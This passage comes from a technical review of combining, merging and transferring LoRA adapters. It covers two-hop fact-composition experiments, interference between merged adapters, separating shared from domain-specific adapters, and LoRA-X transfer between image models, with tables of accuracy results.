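where e_new has a 1 in the place of the new answer and zeros elsewhere, and e_old does the same for the old answer. The vector h acts as a key, which the update compares with the input, and e_new − e_old is the value it writes. On the original prompt, ΔWh is exactly e_new − e_old. On a prompt with activations g, the update makes the same change multiplied by (h·g)/‖h‖².

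Suppose one adapter changes Ana's spouse from Carl to Ben, and another changes Ben's home from Paris to Oslo. Before the adapters are added, the model correctly answers "Where does Ana's spouse live?" with Carl's home, Rome. Afterward, the answer should be Oslo. The question shares "Ana" and "spouse" with the first adapter's key and "live" with the second's, so each adapter responds partially. In a very wide network where all the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the multipliers are about 0.41 and 0.57. Adding both adapters raises Ben's score by 0.41 and Oslo's by 0.57, but Rome keeps its score of 1, so the model still answers Rome.

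Doubling the weight of the second adapter would make Oslo the top answer here, but this would not work if the adapters also stored that Dora's spouse is Finn and that Finn lives in Lima. The second adapter would then raise the scores of Oslo and Lima equally, whether the question was about Ana's spouse or Dora's, because neither question names Ben or Finn. No choice of weights would produce the right city for both questions. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to Arrow and to larger adapter libraries, because these also produce weighted mixtures of stored answers.

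The proof depends heavily on the model having only one layer, which leaves nowhere to do a second lookup. In a deeper model, an early layer could work out that Ana's spouse is Ben, and a later layer could look up where Ben lives. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the case that real language models fail to combine the two facts rests on experiments.

### The two-hop experiments

Chen and colleagues invented 100 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a place. One version used invented names and places, another used invented names with real places, and a third used real names and places in false combinations, such as Barack Obama being married to Madonna. They wrote 50 phrasings of each question and kept some for testing. They used three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7 to 70 billion.

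Accuracy with one adapter for each hop never exceeded 8.8% for any model or version of the data, even with prompts for step-by-step reasoning. The next table covers real names, and every row that combines adapters uses Arrow as the router.

| What the adapters learned | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| One hop each | 1–9% |
| One hop each, plus a third adapter trained on the two-hop questions | 74–100% |
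| Both hops in a single adapter | at most 11% |
| One hop each, plus worked examples about invented people | 74–95% |
| The same examples without the written steps | 1–12% |
| Worked examples in only one of the adapters | 9–35% |
| Worked examples with partly different relations | 43–92% |

The third row weakens the argument against combining adapters. A single adapter trained on both hops did about as badly as two separate ones, so much of the difficulty lies in learning isolated facts by fine-tuning and then connecting them, which merging and routing neither cause nor solve.

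Worked examples that showed the model how to find the spouse first and then the spouse's home helped a lot, using people who didn't appear in the test. This is probably because each written step resembles a question from one adapter's training data, so the router can use one adapter for the first step and the other for the second. That would also explain why averaging the adapters reached only 2% to 15% with the same examples. The one-layer argument no longer applies once the steps are written out, because the model never has to answer both hops at once.

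The facts in each adapter were therefore reusable only in a familiar form. Familiar names also mattered. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 65% when the worked examples used real names and the test used invented ones.

A larger library didn't remove the need for such examples. Chen and colleagues combined five adapters for single relations with five for two-hop combinations, then tested a sixth combination. Most models scored below 10%, but the 70-billion-parameter model reached 21% in one setting.

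Chen and colleagues also trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on versions with an extra condition, then tested on problems with two extra conditions. Averaging the adapters raised accuracy from 5% to 10% in a small general-purpose model but lowered it from 68% to 34% in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the adapters, which were trained on solutions in ordinary language, made the mathematics models less likely to solve problems with code. This can explain only part of the drop, because just 12% of the smaller mathematics model's original solutions contained code, while its accuracy fell by about half. Testing each adapter alone on the hardest problems would show whether the loss came from combining them or from the training data.

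### What library builders claim

People who build adapter libraries often make a narrower claim than the one Chen and colleagues dispute. *SCALE-LoRA* (2026) describes adapters as "composable capability units" and cites as support LoraHub, which needs a few examples of the new task, and AdapterSoup, which averages adapters in compatible settings. Neither shows that a library can solve an arbitrary new problem without data. *SCALE-LoRA* also checks adapters after retrieval, so its designers evidently don't assume that plausible adapters will work together.

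Another reply is that skills may combine better than facts. Prabhakar and colleagues improved results on difficult mathematical word problems by combining adapters for separate skills, with a fitted weight for each. Chen and colleagues accept this result but object that the test mostly changed the numbers in familiar problems. When Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on half of their own two-hop questions, LLaMA-7B answered 21% of the other half correctly, compared with 3% to 4% for methods without fitting. So even a little data from the new task helps, but it does not make the combination reliable.

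Much of the dispute is about what counts as a new task. A library of adapters can help with a task similar to one it already covers, especially if the user has examples. The two-hop questions are new in a stronger sense, because answering them requires a step that neither adapter learned.

### Interference between merged adapters

Merging can fail even when each adapter works well alone, and one cause is that their updates differ in size. If two perpendicular updates have sizes 10 and 1, their average points within six degrees of the larger one. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that such differences in size make merged LoRA adapters worse, and that merging methods designed for full fine-tuning do poorly on them. Its method averages the sizes separately and adjusts the directions to be closer to perpendicular.

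Existing merging methods also often fail when some tasks require a category and others a number, according to *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (Lee, Jeong and Yoon, 2026). Lee, Jeong and Yoon choose the merging weights from the geometry of each adapter's A matrix, using a change they observed in it during training. This change is a further sign that A doesn't always stay at its random starting values.

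A more surprising kind of interference would be a merged model doing something that neither adapter was meant to do. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports a case like this in Qwen3-14B. One rank-16 adapter came from further pretraining on medical text and the other from instruction tuning. The merged update was

αΔW₁ + (1 − α)ΔW₂

where ΔW₁ is the medical update and α ranged from 0 to 1. As α increased, the model more often wrote out its reasoning, although the prompt forbade it.

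The headline result, that such reasoning became 3 to 15 times as common, compares the medical adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0). Neither is a mixture, so the increase doesn't show what merging does. The medical adapter may follow instructions less well, or it may have learned to write out reasoning from its training data, which Zou acknowledges could contain examples. A mixture that wrote out its reasoning more often than either adapter alone would be better evidence.

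Zou also found that one direction in the output scores is associated with written reasoning. Suppressing it in a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model reduced failures to follow the prompt from over 80% to under 35%. The direction therefore affects that model's behaviour, but the model contained no merged adapters, so the experiment can't show that it causes interference between adapters.

### Separating shared from domain-specific adapters

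If interference comes from adapters using the same directions, one could give them different directions from the start. Takama, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *Separating Shared and Domain-Specific LoRAs for Multi-Domain Learning*, using a model that recognises human actions in videos. The model had one adapter shared by all three video collections and a separate adapter for each. They confined the shared adapter's output to the strongest output directions of W, which hold 95% of its squared size, and the separate adapters' output to the remaining directions. In another version, they also added a penalty that pushed the three separate adapters apart.

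The table shows accuracy in percent when only the last block has separate adapters, and when every layer has them.

| Separate adapters | Constraint | UCF101 | Kinetics-400 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last block | None | 92.7 | 58.1 | 66.1 |
| Last block | Shared apart from separate | 92.9 | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| Last block | All apart | 91.7 | 57.8 | 66.5 |
| Every layer | None | 90.5 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
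| Every layer | Shared apart from separate | 90.4 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
| Every layer | All apart | 91.3 | 58.0 | 63.2 |

The largest gain from full separation was 0.8 points, and the largest loss was 3.1. The improvement on HMDB51 in the last-block version amounts to about six videos. Separate directions evidently help little here, perhaps because the adapters weren't interfering with each other anyway.

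The constraint also doesn't guarantee that the shared adapter learns what the domains have in common. It controls which directions each adapter writes along, but any direction could carry information specific to one collection. Takama and colleagues could test this by swapping the separate adapters between collections. If those adapters hold the domain-specific information, swapping them should hurt performance far more than removing them.

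### Moving an adapter to another base model

All the combinations so far keep the same base model. Moving an adapter to a different one is harder because the entries of a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Two models can compute the same function even if the first stores a feature in entry 5 and the second stores it in entry 80. An adapter trained on the first model to read entry 5 would read the wrong feature in the second.

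In *LoRA-X*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) designed an adapter to transfer between models without retraining. They decompose the source model's weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, keep its leading singular vectors fixed, and train only changes to the corresponding singular values. In their image experiments, they train 320 numbers per matrix. The adapter can strengthen or weaken connections that the source model already has, but it can't add new input or output directions.

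If the source and target matrices have the same shape, the alignment step projects the update onto the target's singular vectors:

ΔW_target = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW_source V_t V_tᵀ

For a square matrix of full rank, if U_t and V_t contain all the singular vectors, then U_t U_tᵀ and V_t V_tᵀ are both the identity matrix, so the projection copies the update unchanged.

For matrices of different shapes, the method finds a linear map from the source's singular vectors to the target's. In effect, it replaces the source's strongest direction with the target's strongest, the second with the second, and so on. This could correct for a rotation of the hidden states, which copying can't do. But it relies on corresponding directions appearing in the same order in both models, and near-ties between singular values could easily change that order.

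Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested the method on image styles. They trained an adapter for a style called BlueFire on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and moved it to Realistic Vision 3.0, a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A score that predicts human preferences was 0.332 for the moved adapter and 0.331 for one trained directly on the target. The diversity of the images was also similar, at 0.540 and 0.524 respectively. Moving the adapter therefore didn't make the images worse by these measures. The scores don't by themselves establish that the style transferred, because a model without any adapter might also score well, but sample images give some evidence that it did. When adapters were moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a more efficient version, the new kind reproduced the style, while an ordinary LoRA adapter did not.

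Farhadzadeh and colleagues measure the subspace overlap between the source and target models' weight matrices, and use the adapter only in layers that are similar enough. Only the overlap between leading singular directions can distinguish closely related models from unrelated ones, because two full-rank square matrices always have an overlap of 1 if all their singular vectors are counted.

The models in these image tests were closely related. Besides testing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers moved adapters from the larger Stable Diffusion XL to two models derived from it, the smaller, distilled SSD-1B and a version of Realistic Vision. Models derived from the same base keep much of its internal structure, which is probably why a nearly unchanged adapter still works. Moving an adapter between two separately pretrained models would be a much stronger test of whether its directions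 mean anything outside the model it was trained on.
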